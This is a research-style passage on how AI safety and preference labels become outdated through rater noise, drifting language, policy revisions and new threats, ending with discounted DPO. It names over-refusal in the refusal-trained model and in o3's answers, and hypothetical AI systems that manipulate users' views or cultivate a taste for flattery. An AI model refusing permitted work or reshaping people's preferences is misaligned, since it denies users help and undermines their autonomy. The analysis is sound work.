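Preferences between chatbot responses seem to be at least as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 51 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other 24 judgments may have changed to ties rather than reversed, and ten people is a small sample.

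Some raters may have had no preference to begin with. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave practically random answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They sort raters' answers into four types and recommend a different treatment for each:

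- A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no view. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is a view that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. It calls for a better question and cautious use.
- A measurement artefact comes from a misread task or a confusing form, so the developer should fix the form or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference is suitable for training, even if other people disagree with it.

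In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, researchers found 44 cases where one person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could reasonably see as either balanced or evasive. The classifications are interpretations, and because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings, the numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

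Small changes in wording can also shift ratings in ways that look like changed norms. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. A developer who rewords prompts between two rounds of labelling may therefore see changes unrelated to anyone's values.

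The choice of raters also affects the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater by dividing how much the rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, by how much they vary in a random selection of the same rater's scores. Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. In simulations with few raters per prompt, removing the high-ratio raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

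It is doubtful that the new verdicts are better. The ratio compares scores for different prompts, so a rater who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from serious ones also gets a high ratio. The filter may therefore remove discerning raters along with erratic ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter improves reward models. A developer who introduced it between two rounds could flip almost a fifth of the verdicts even if norms had not changed.

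New raters can have an even larger effect. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while two returning raters marked 30.0% and 24.7%. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces much of the disagreement in its case study to raters' stable personal leanings. A fair comparison over time therefore needs some of the same raters, or at least a shared set of items that both old and new raters label.

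Measuring inconsistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents per label, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

### Correcting for noise

These repeats make it possible to estimate how many views have really changed. Suppose that 10% of safety labels flip when the same raters judge the same items again on the same day, and 16% flip when they do so two years later. Hardly anyone's values change in an afternoon, so the 10% is noise. Let $q$ be the same-day flip rate, $r$ the two-year flip rate and $c$ the share of items on which the rater's underlying view has changed. If the view is unchanged, the two answers differ with probability $q$. If it has changed, they differ unless a slip hides the change, so the probability is $1-q$. Together:

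$$r = (1-c)\,q + c\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{r-q}{1-2q} = \frac{0.16-0.10}{1-0.20} = 0.075$$

About 7.5% of the views have changed. Simple subtraction gives 6%, which is too low because noise hides some real changes.

The views behind 75 of the 1,000 labels have changed, and about 68 of these changes show up as flips. About 92 more flips come from the 925 labels where views haven't changed. Only 42% of the 160 flips therefore reflect a real change, so a developer who replaced every flipped label with the newer answer would mostly be replacing one noisy answer with another.

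Asking the rater again today is of limited help, because the original answer may have been the mistake. If the rater gives the new answer again, the chance of a real change rises only to 58%. If the rater also gave the old answer twice during the original labelling, it rises to 93%. Developers should therefore ask raters the same question twice during the original labelling, since they can't collect those repeats afterwards.

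The direction of the flips helps to separate a new norm from individual changes of mind. People who change their minds for personal reasons may go either way, so their flips would partly cancel out. If the flips were only noise, about 80 labels should go from "allowed" to "not allowed" and about 80 the other way. If a stricter norm caused all 75 changes, about 114 would flip to "not allowed" and 46 to "allowed". Statisticians test such an imbalance with McNemar's test.

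The estimate of 7.5% assumes that the same people answer both times, that their slips are independent and equally likely in both directions, and that the noise rate is the same for every item and on both dates. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

| What is different | Real change |
|---|---|
| The raters have become less careful, and their same-day flip rate is now 20% | About 1% |
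| Raters remembered their first answers on the same day, and the real noise rate is 14% | About 3% |
| Half of the items have 2% noise and half have 18%, and all the change is in the easy half | About 6% |
| The same, but all the change is in the hard half | About 9% |

The first case is a reason to measure same-day flips on both dates. The last two are reasons to calculate separately for easy and hard items, especially since Keswani and colleagues found such large differences between them. Slips may also go mostly one way, for instance if hurried raters often miss harm but rarely see harm that isn't there. The developer then needs separate error rates for harmful and harmless items.

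The 6–20% from the kidney study can't go directly into the formula either, because response stability compares each answer with the person's usual one, whereas $q$ compares two answers with each other. Someone who randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will contradict themselves in $2 \times 0.20 \times 0.80 = 32\%$ of pairs.

Small samples are another problem. With 1,000 labels in each test, the 95% range around 7.5% runs from about 4% to 11%, and with 100 labels in each, it includes zero.

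### Evidence of change over years

Research on hate speech covers longer periods. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 language models and moderation tools, all now fairly old, handle changing language. One of their examples is "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult.

In the first experiment, the models classified Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not. The researchers scored each year separately with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts and rarely flags others. GPT-4o, the best of the 20 models overall, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones.

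But the mix of posts changed too. One model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labeled every post harmless, its scores imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample in 2017 to under 30% in 2022. F1 for a category tends to fall when the category becomes rarer, even if the model classifies each kind of post as accurately as before. With these estimated shares, the changed mix alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 0.64. Most of its decline may therefore come from label shift rather than a change in what words mean.

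The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair mean the same thing, but one uses a new word, such as "doomscrolling", or an old word in a new sense, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel cars. A model that understands the new usage should give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models gave the two sentences different labels in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Some models never did, but only because they gave every sentence the same label.

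Di Bonaventura and colleagues then found that scores on four widely used hate speech benchmarks with fixed examples did not predict which models would do well in these experiments. The rank correlations ran from −0.28 to −0.15 with the first experiment and from −0.31 to 0.19 with the second. With only 20 models, the 90% confidence intervals are wide and all include zero, so the results don't establish that models with good benchmark scores tend to do poorly on changing language. But a strong positive correlation with the first experiment is unlikely, since none of its intervals goes above 0.24. Correlations among the four benchmarks were somewhat higher, at 0.36 on average.

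Word lists can help developers find labels that such shifts have affected. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for English words that have gained a derogatory meaning while keeping a harmless one. They started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive words and narrowed these to 2,503 using dictionary definitions and word counts from old newspapers and recent online posts. They then gave a language model the definitions without the words, so that a word's present reputation would not influence the model, and 522 candidates remained.

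Two Gemini models then judged each candidate twice, once as an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. A word counted as shifted if it was judged offensive in only one role. Manual checks left 19 words, including "snowflake", "ratchet" and "karen". The role-play was unreliable, with repeated runs of the same model overlapping by only about 20%, so the researchers combined ten runs per model and kept the words that both models had found.

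A developer could search a dataset for these words, but a person would have to read each match in context, because an old label that allows "a snowflake landed on my sleeve" is still right. The list also covers a much longer period than any AI training data, so some of its words, such as "swine", became insults centuries before anyone labelled data for a chatbot. "Karen" acquired its present meaning recently enough that older labels may miss it. All 19 words became more offensive, so the list can't help find outdated labels for slurs that the people they target have since reclaimed. Franzese and colleagues attribute the lack of reclaimed words to their historical sources, which are mainly newspapers and rarely printed abuse.

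Both projects show that the language around safety labels changes. Neither had the same people judge the same posts years apart, so they don't show what share of old labels raters would now reverse.

### Whose judgement should count

A developer with good evidence that views have changed still has to choose which view to train on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of making this choice. Each can either reward an AI system for influencing people in ways they might not want, or make it too cautious to be very useful.

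The best argument for trusting the later judgement is that people learn. In a trial reported in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated chatbot conversations straight away, and software asked them to reconsider when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after travel advice. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, and participants said this was because they had since checked the answer or seen how things turned out. Methods that give recent labels more weight rely on the same argument.

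The most serious objection is that the AI system may itself have caused the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to love them if a system kept showing them to him. He would rate the first exposure −100 by his present values and each later one +100 by his new values. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If only his final view counts, even the first exposure looks like a success.

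Preference labels carry a similar risk. A rater who has used a chatbot every day for two years may have come to like its flattery, and new labels from that rater would reward the chatbot for a taste it helped to create. Defenders of the later judgement can reply that many changes have nothing to do with AI, and that a developer can partly check whether a particular change does. If people who rarely use chatbots have changed their views in the same way, the chatbot is a less likely cause. The check isn't conclusive, because those people also read text written by chatbots.

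Sticking to the earlier judgement seems to remove a system's incentive to change people's views, since the new views wouldn't count. It also lets people commit themselves in advance. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food anyway.

Even under this rule, a system can have a reason to change people. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. The earlier view may also be the worse one. A therapy chatbot that follows a user's initial preferences could encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question. Similarly, keeping every label from 2021 would permanently hold models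 to society's norms from that year.

A third option is to follow the judgement that people would stand by after careful reflection, whenever they made it. This gives neither date automatic priority and excludes views that come from tiredness or manipulation, but such judgements are hard to recognise. Many participants in the kidney study considered fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, which would favour their earlier answers, or may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. A developer could show raters both of their answers and ask which one they stand by and why, but somebody would still have to make a value judgement about what counts as proper reflection.

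The remaining option is to follow neither. For non-attitudes this is clearly right, because there is no view to follow. For real disagreements between earlier and later selves, Carroll and colleagues propose that a system should act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. This protects people from influence that any version of them would regret, but it can rule out almost every action, and in Bob's case it rules out all of them.

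The equivalent for a dataset would be to delete every pair on which old and new labels disagree. That isn't neutral either, because the model will still respond to prompts like those in the deleted pairs, using what it learned from its other training data.

For a dataset that serves the general public, the later judgement is a reasonable default if raters give it consistently and people who rarely use the system have come to share it. The case for the earlier judgement is stronger when someone has asked in advance to be held to it, as Alice did.

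## When safety rules and known threats change

Safety labels are usually meant to reflect the developer's written policy, not the rater's own judgement, so a rater who disagrees with a rule should still apply it. This makes labels more consistent, but it also ties them to the policy's text, so one edit can make thousands of labels outdated in a day.

### Kinds of revision

Which labels go out of date depends on how the rules change. When a developer adds a new category of prohibited responses, only the labels on responses that raters used to allow can become outdated. For example, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended its rules on self-harm in October 2025 to cover signs of delusions and mania. Earlier raters may have accepted a response that went along with a user's belief that the neighbours were sending coded messages, but under the new rule they should reject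 it.

Changing an exemption can flip labels in either direction. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) lists content that Facebook banned next to related content that it permitted. Users could post instructions for making explosives if the purpose was clearly non-violent, such as fireworks, education or fishing. Removing fishing from that list would have flipped labels to "not allowed" only on instructions for making explosives for fishing, while adding a new exemption would have flipped some labels to "allowed".

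Moving a severity threshold affects only the cases between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose raters scored harm from 0 to 100 and the developer lowers the limit from 60 to 40. Only items with scores between 40 and 60 change, and a short script can relabel them. If the raters recorded only "allowed" or "not allowed", someone has to reread items to find the ones that change.

A developer can also change how the model should respond to a risky prompt, for instance by asking for partial help instead of a refusal. The prompt is as risky as before, but many preference labels on responses to it now mark the wrong response as preferred.

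Finally, a developer can change who may override a rule. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the versions of the Model Spec before and after a revision in October 2026. A rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, such as deleted files, had moved from a level that nobody can override to one that users can. This could change a label only if the user in the example had asked the model to ignore side effects.

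### One question under three rules

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Under the old rule, the model refused outright if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like a prompt that did. The new rule applies to the response and prohibits "meaningful facilitation", which means help that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. In the paper's example, a user asks about the most effective methods of car thieves, and the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods but not detailed guidance.

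The third rule in this table is a made-up example in which a wave of thefts leads the developer to permit only advice on protecting a car.

| Rule | Is an overview of common methods allowed? | Overview or bare refusal: which is chosen? | Bare refusal or step-by-step instructions: which is chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anything that resembles a request for help with wrongdoing | No | Refusal | Refusal |
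| Refuse only meaningful facilitation | Yes | Overview | Refusal |
| Give only advice on protecting a car | No | Refusal | Refusal |

The middle verdict reverses twice and the right one never changes, so a developer who deleted every old label on this prompt would lose some that are still correct. The label also stays the same if the user says they plan to steal a car, because the 2025 rule still requires refusing even general information in that case.

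In the new training method, one reward model scores how helpful a response is and another scores how well it complies with the rule. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. With made-up scores, a bare refusal might get a reward of $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, the overview $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$, and step-by-step instructions $0.9 \times 0 = 0$. If the developer then adopted the third rule, the overview's safety score might drop to 0.2, which would lower its reward to $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$, less than the refusal's. The overview is as useful to the reader as before, so only $s$ has to change. This is a reason to record the two judgements separately, because a single "better" or "worse" label mixes them.

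Labels made under the old rule often classify the prompt, but the new rule requires a judgement about the response. A label that marks the car theft question as unsafe doesn't show whether a particular answer gives too much detail.

The new rule is also stricter in some cases. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to training that focused on the user's apparent intent. Under the new rule, the detailed answer is a violation however the user words the request, so some old "allowed" labels on innocent-looking prompts are outdated too.

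### Revisions on record

The table lists dated revisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. For the first revision, Yuan and colleagues say the model can now give general information in response to prompts it used to refuse. The other entries in the last column are inferences from the changes to the text, because neither company lists the affected labels.

| Date | Revision | Earlier labels it would probably overturn |
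|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | OpenAI moves from hard refusals to safe completions | Pairs that favour a bare refusal over safe partial help, or a detailed answer to a risky question that looks innocent |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI extends its self-harm rules to delusions and mania, and adds a section on users' real-world relationships | Pairs whose chosen response confirms a delusion or encourages a lonely user to rely on the chatbot |
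| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Pairs whose chosen response helps a teenager do something dangerous or hide it |
| January 2026 | Anthropic replaces its list of principles with a constitution that gives reasons | Pairs that one principle decided although other considerations favoured the other response |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI clarifies how models should handle false premises and removes guidance meant for older models | Pairs whose chosen response accepts a false premise |
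| 29 October 2026 | OpenAI reorganises its rules around five values and drops most rules about style | Few outright, but pairs decided on style lose their basis |

These dates only roughly indicate which rules a label follows. Yuan and colleagues described safe completions on 11 August 2025, when GPT-5 already used them, but OpenAI didn't add them to the Model Spec until 12 September. A label from late August may therefore already follow the new rule. OpenAI also says that the Model Spec leaves out some distinctions in its internal rules, so those distinctions can change without public notice. The 2025 revision did not abolish refusals, since the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still refers to categories that require "refusal or safe completion".

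The December revision is also hard to apply to old data, because many stored conversations contain no clues to the user's age. A response that is fine for an adult may break the new rules if the user is 15. Without a clue such as a mention of school or parents, a rater can't tell whether the label is outdated.

Anthropic's revision is even harder to trace because it changes how a judge decides. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the old principles as standalone, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, gives the example of choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. Suppose a student asks how segregation laws worked. One response explains the laws frankly and quotes their language, while the other stays vague to avoid offence. A judge who applied that principle alone might choose the vague response, but one who understood the reason for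 it would probably prefer the frank one. The two judges would agree on most pairs, and no keyword search will find the pairs on which they would disagree.

Anthropic's new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), covers the company's general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The same label can therefore be outdated for one model and still correct for another.

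The amount of rewritten text is a poor guide to how many labels change. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 2026 version as reorganised around five values, such as harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz found it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice. The one new threshold for illicit behaviour in 2025 probably changed more labels than this rewrite.

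Deleting a rule doesn't necessarily reverse the labels made under it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the October version of the Model Spec dropped most style rules. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI counted sections on loving humanity and being curious as style. If annotators preferred the more curious of two responses, the rule that supported their choice is gone, but the new version gives no reason to prefer the other response. Similarly, the Model Spec once advised models to show their work on difficult calculations before answering. OpenAI says newer models learn this without the advice, so a label that rewards it is unnecessary but not wrong.

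Rules can also change before raters finish labeling. Lilian Weng, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, told VentureBeat in 2024 that teams using human feedback spend a lot of time discussing the finer points of a rule, and that by the end the rule "may have already evolved". Weng was introducing rule-based rewards, in which an AI model scores responses against written rules. If developers revise a rule while raters are working, one batch can contain labels made under two versions. Raters who followed their instructions may then seem to disagree, and a developer who doesn't know about the change may mistake this for label noise.

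Vague instructions would need fewer revisions, but Weng also warned that they produce worse data, because people can't reliably follow an instruction like "pick which one is safer". A detailed rule gives more consistent labels, but those labels all go out of date together when the rule changes.

### New knowledge about threats

Safety labels can also go out of date while the rules stay the same, because applying a rule against harmful content depends on what people know to be harmful. When claims about bogus COVID-19 treatments appeared, Facebook already had a rule against content that could lead to imminent physical harm. Halevy and colleagues report that the company clarified its guidance so that reviewers would apply this rule to the new claims. A check that looked only for rule changes would have missed this change in guidance.

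A hypothetical example from computer code is clearer. A user asks for a program that reads settings from uploaded files. In January, a rater prefers a short response that uses a software library to a longer one that works without it. In March, a researcher discovers that a flaw in the library lets attackers take over the computer, so the short response is now dangerous. In May, the library's maintainers release a fixed version. The January label is right again if the short response installs the latest version, but still outdated if it specifies the flawed version.

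The flaw was already there in January, so the answer was never safe. But the rater judged it correctly on the evidence available, so the label is outdated rather than noisy. If the developer corrects the label in April but doesn't release the retrained model until June, the model will avoid a library that has by then been safe for a month. A warning supplied when the model runs would take effect sooner and be easier to withdraw.

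New knowledge can also make a restricted answer harmless. In March, a developer might reasonably forbid detailed explanations of the flaw, since attackers could use them against every program that relies on the library. Once nearly everyone has installed the fix, the same explanation is useful teaching material. Changing the label back in May could be too early, because many people take months to install a fix after its release.

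Wide publication is a weaker reason to relax a label, because a model can make a crime much easier by combining scattered facts that are already public. The argument for relaxing the label is that an answer adds little if anyone can find the same information in a library. OpenAI's 2025 rule is partly consistent with this argument, since it considers how much a response lowers the barrier to harm and permits overviews of commonly known criminal methods. An "allowed" label under such a rule depends on what is common knowledge at the time. However, the rule also treats step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting as possible forms of facilitation. A developer should therefore ask whether comparable help is widely available, not only whether the facts are.

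Some threats, unlike most facts, change in response to the labels themselves. Halevy and colleagues note that people who post banned content adapt as they learn how social networks detect it. The better a classifier catches what raters have labelled, the more reason they have to try something else. This is covariate drift, so the developer needs new examples more than corrected labels.

### Measuring the effect of old labels

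Yuan and colleagues provide a fairly direct estimate of how much outdated refusal labels harm a model. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, which used refusals for one and safe completions for the other. External reviewers compared the two versions' answers to the prompts about illicit behaviour in a 2,000-prompt evaluation sample. The reviewers judged 87% of the refusal-trained version's answers safe, compared with 90% for the safe-completion version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

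These reviewers never saw OpenAI's rules, so they weren't just rewarding the model that followed the latest version. The company's automatic grading is less neutral, because its helpfulness scale of 1 to 4 gives a hard refusal the lowest score by definition. On clearly malicious prompts, the newer model gained more than a point on that scale. The experiment also changed both the reward formula and the desired response, so it measures the effect of the whole change in method, not the labels alone.

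In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) ran a broader test comparing models from different years. They wrote 596 prompts to test 225 specific points in OpenAI's rules, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each response against the current text.

| Model | Responses that comply with the current rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
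| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI attributes only a small part of the 17-point improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking to changed rules, and the later scores support this. OpenAI released GPT-5 Thinking before the revisions of September, October and December 2025, yet it did at least as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking. The two-point difference between them could be due to chance with only 596 prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking may also have graded its own answers too leniently. Scoring every model under both the rules from its training period and the current rules would show the effect of the revisions much more clearly.

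None of these scores isolates the effect of new threats. A suitable test would train a classifier on threats known before a certain date and score it on later ones. It also needs a second classifier, trained on the same number of examples but including some from the later period, because later threats may simply be harder to detect. These made-up results show why:

| Classifier | Earlier threats caught | Later threats caught |
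|---|---|---|
| Trained on earlier threats only | 90% | 70% |
| Trained on both periods | 88% | 83% |

The first classifier's score falls by 20 points, but the second one's also falls, by 5 points, even though it was trained on examples from the later period. The 13-point gap between them on later threats is therefore a better estimate of how much old training data lowers the score. The comparison is fair only if both classifiers raise equally many false alarms, since a classifier can catch more threats just by flagging more of everything.

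### Who keeps safety labels current

Public safety benchmarks, the test sets researchers use to compare how safely models behave, are often never updated. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). Only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had made no updates since publication and had no plans to make any.

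Three of the five developers said they expected the meaning of safety to shift, and the developer of a mental health benchmark described "playing catch up" with online communities that find ways around safeguards. But updates took time and money, and developers got little reward for making them. One had planned to maintain a benchmark but lost the incentive because nobody could tell whether anyone was using it. The mental health developer also had trouble getting new data.

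Even the one developer who did make updates was mainly worried that AI companies might train on published prompts, after which a good score no longer means much. This developer therefore gives each dataset an estimated expiry date. Replacing leaked prompts keeps a test difficult, but if the new prompts follow the old rule, their labels will be just as outdated. The interviewers explicitly asked about changes in meaning, but the participants kept returning to leaks and to tests that had become too easy.

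Developers seem to take more care with the tests they use themselves. People who worked in industry told Li and colleagues that their companies rely on internal evaluations instead of published benchmarks, and update them with user logs, feedback and the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Guo and Wolfe likewise plan to revise their prompts as OpenAI's rules change. A company that writes the rules learns of each revision immediately and has a product that depends on it, whereas an academic may not hear about the revision or know who uses the benchmark.

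Five interviews can't show how common neglect is, especially since the researchers recruited mostly through their own contacts. The participants worked on topics such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so developers of cybersecurity tests may behave differently. The study also covers test sets, so it doesn't show how well companies maintain their training labels. Still, a recent download date or a large number of citations doesn't show that anyone has checked a public benchmark's labels since publication. Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have no system comparable to the version numbers and retirement notices used for software libraries.

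## Giving older labels less weight

Checking labels one at a time is slow, and finding those outdated by changed norms takes repeat judgements that few developers have collected. An easier repair needs only the date of each label. The developer leaves the dataset unchanged but gives older labels less weight in training, on the assumption that they are more likely to be outdated. Son and colleagues, who added a time variable to the Bradley-Terry formula, built this idea into DPO and called the result non-stationary DPO, after the statistical term for a process whose behaviour changes over time.

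### From dated scores to a discounted loss

The developer first divides the collection period into time steps, numbered from 1 to $T-1$, where $T$ is the present. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model a response to a given prompt has a single score. Here it has one for each step $t$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(s_w(t) - s_l(t)\big)$$

Response A can now score higher than B in step 10 and lower in step 90, so two labels that contradict each other may both be right for their time. The developer wants the scores for step $T$, when people will use the model, but has no labels from that step. Son and colleagues don't try to model how the scores move. They fit the present scores to the whole dataset and give each label a weight that shrinks with age:

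$$w_i = \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Here $t_i$ is the step in which the rater gave label $i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount. A label from the newest step, $T-1$, has an exponent of zero and counts in full. A label one step older has weight $\gamma$, the next $\gamma^2$, and so on. The new loss multiplies each pair's term in the DPO loss by its weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

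The scores come from the trained model and the reference model, as in ordinary DPO, so the method adds negligible computation. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, all the weights approach 1 too, and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model, shows where the discount acts:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\beta \sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, \sigma(s_l - s_w)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

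The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The factor $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to the opposite verdict, so ordinary DPO updates most strongly on pairs whose labels conflict with the model. Suppose the model already gives B a 90% chance of beating A. An old label for A then has a factor of 0.9 and a new label for B a factor of 0.1, so the old label has nine times as much effect on the update. If the old label is 30 steps old and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the discount reduces its factor to 0.19, which still gives it about twice the effect of the new label.

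### 80 old labels against 20 new ones

Take a dataset with 80 old labels that favour A and 20 labels from the newest step that favour B. If each old label has weight $w$, the fitted probability $p$ that a rater prefers A is the old labels' share of the total weight:

$$p = \frac{80w}{80w + 20}$$

Without a discount, $w = 1$ and $p = 0.80$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and labels from 30 steps back, $w = 0.95^{30} \approx 0.215$. The 80 old labels then count as about 17, and $p$ falls to 0.46, so the model slightly favours B.

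| Age of the old labels, in steps | Weight of each | The 80 labels count as | Fitted probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 13.5 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 27 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 17 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.16 |

With a discount of 0.95 per step, a label's weight has a half-life of $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.95 \approx 13.5$ steps. The old labels outnumber the new ones four to one, so it takes two half-lives, or about 27 steps, for their total weight to fall to that of the new ones. If everybody now prefers B, the probability of A should be close to zero, so the fit is still poor at 30 steps. A discount of 0.90 would lower the fitted probability of A at that point to 0.14.

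The effect of a discount depends on how long a step is. A discount of 0.95 halves a label's weight in about three months if steps are weekly, but takes more than a year if they are monthly. Others can therefore reproduce a published discount only if the developer also states the step length.

When labels arrive at a steady rate over a long period, the new ones outweigh the old ones exactly one half-life after a change. A developer can therefore choose the half-life by deciding how long the model may lag behind. A short half-life wastes data, however. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is:

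$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 10,000 labels spread evenly over 100 steps, a discount of 0.95 per step gives an effective size of about 3,850, and 0.90 gives about 1,900. If no preference has changed, the developer has paid for 10,000 labels but gets the precision of a much smaller dataset.

### Sliding windows and dates in prompts

A sliding window is a cruder method that keeps every label from the last $w$ steps at full weight and drops the rest. In the example, a window of 31 steps keeps all 80 old labels, and the probability of A stays at 0.80. A window of 30 steps drops them all, and the probability falls to zero.

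Son and colleagues compared windowing and discounting on artificial data in which preferences did not change during the last third of the period. The best window was 33 steps, almost exactly the length of that stable stretch. A window of 10 steps reached similar accuracy more slowly, and long windows did worse because they included labels from before the stable stretch. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for every discount from 0.5 to 0.97, which corresponds to half-lives from 1 to 23 steps. This range was probably wide partly because the task was simple. Eight numbers fully described the preferences at each step, so labels from a few steps were enough to learn them.

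Another option is to write the date into the prompt and train with ordinary DPO. In principle this loses no information, because the model could learn that "30" was the right number of NATO members in 2021 and "32" is right today. But it brought no meaningful improvement when Son and colleagues tried it on drifting survey answers. The test step came after every step in the training data, so the model had to infer that the latest pattern would continue. The steps were also invented, whereas a model's pretraining text contains a great deal about a real year such as 2021. Real dates might work better, although Guan and colleagues found that models were poor at matching medical guidelines to years. The test used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

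### What the regret bound promises

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly their method can do. They measure this by regret, the average reward of the best possible model at step $T$ minus the average reward of the trained one. The proof covers a simplified model that scores a response as a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. Let $\theta_t^*$ be the list of weights that would be best at step $t$. The drift budget $B_T$ limits how far these weights move in total:

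$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta_{t+1}^* - \theta_t^* \rVert_2 \le B_T$$

The movement can be gradual or come in one jump. For $n$ labels, the result is:

$$\text{regret} = \tilde{O}\!\left(d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4}\right) \qquad \text{when} \qquad \gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. More drift requires a smaller $\gamma$, which means faster forgetting. The formula reflects a trade-off between two errors. Learning error comes from having too few labels, and tracking error comes from labels that reflect earlier preferences. Faster forgetting reduces tracking error but increases learning error, because it leaves less data to learn from.

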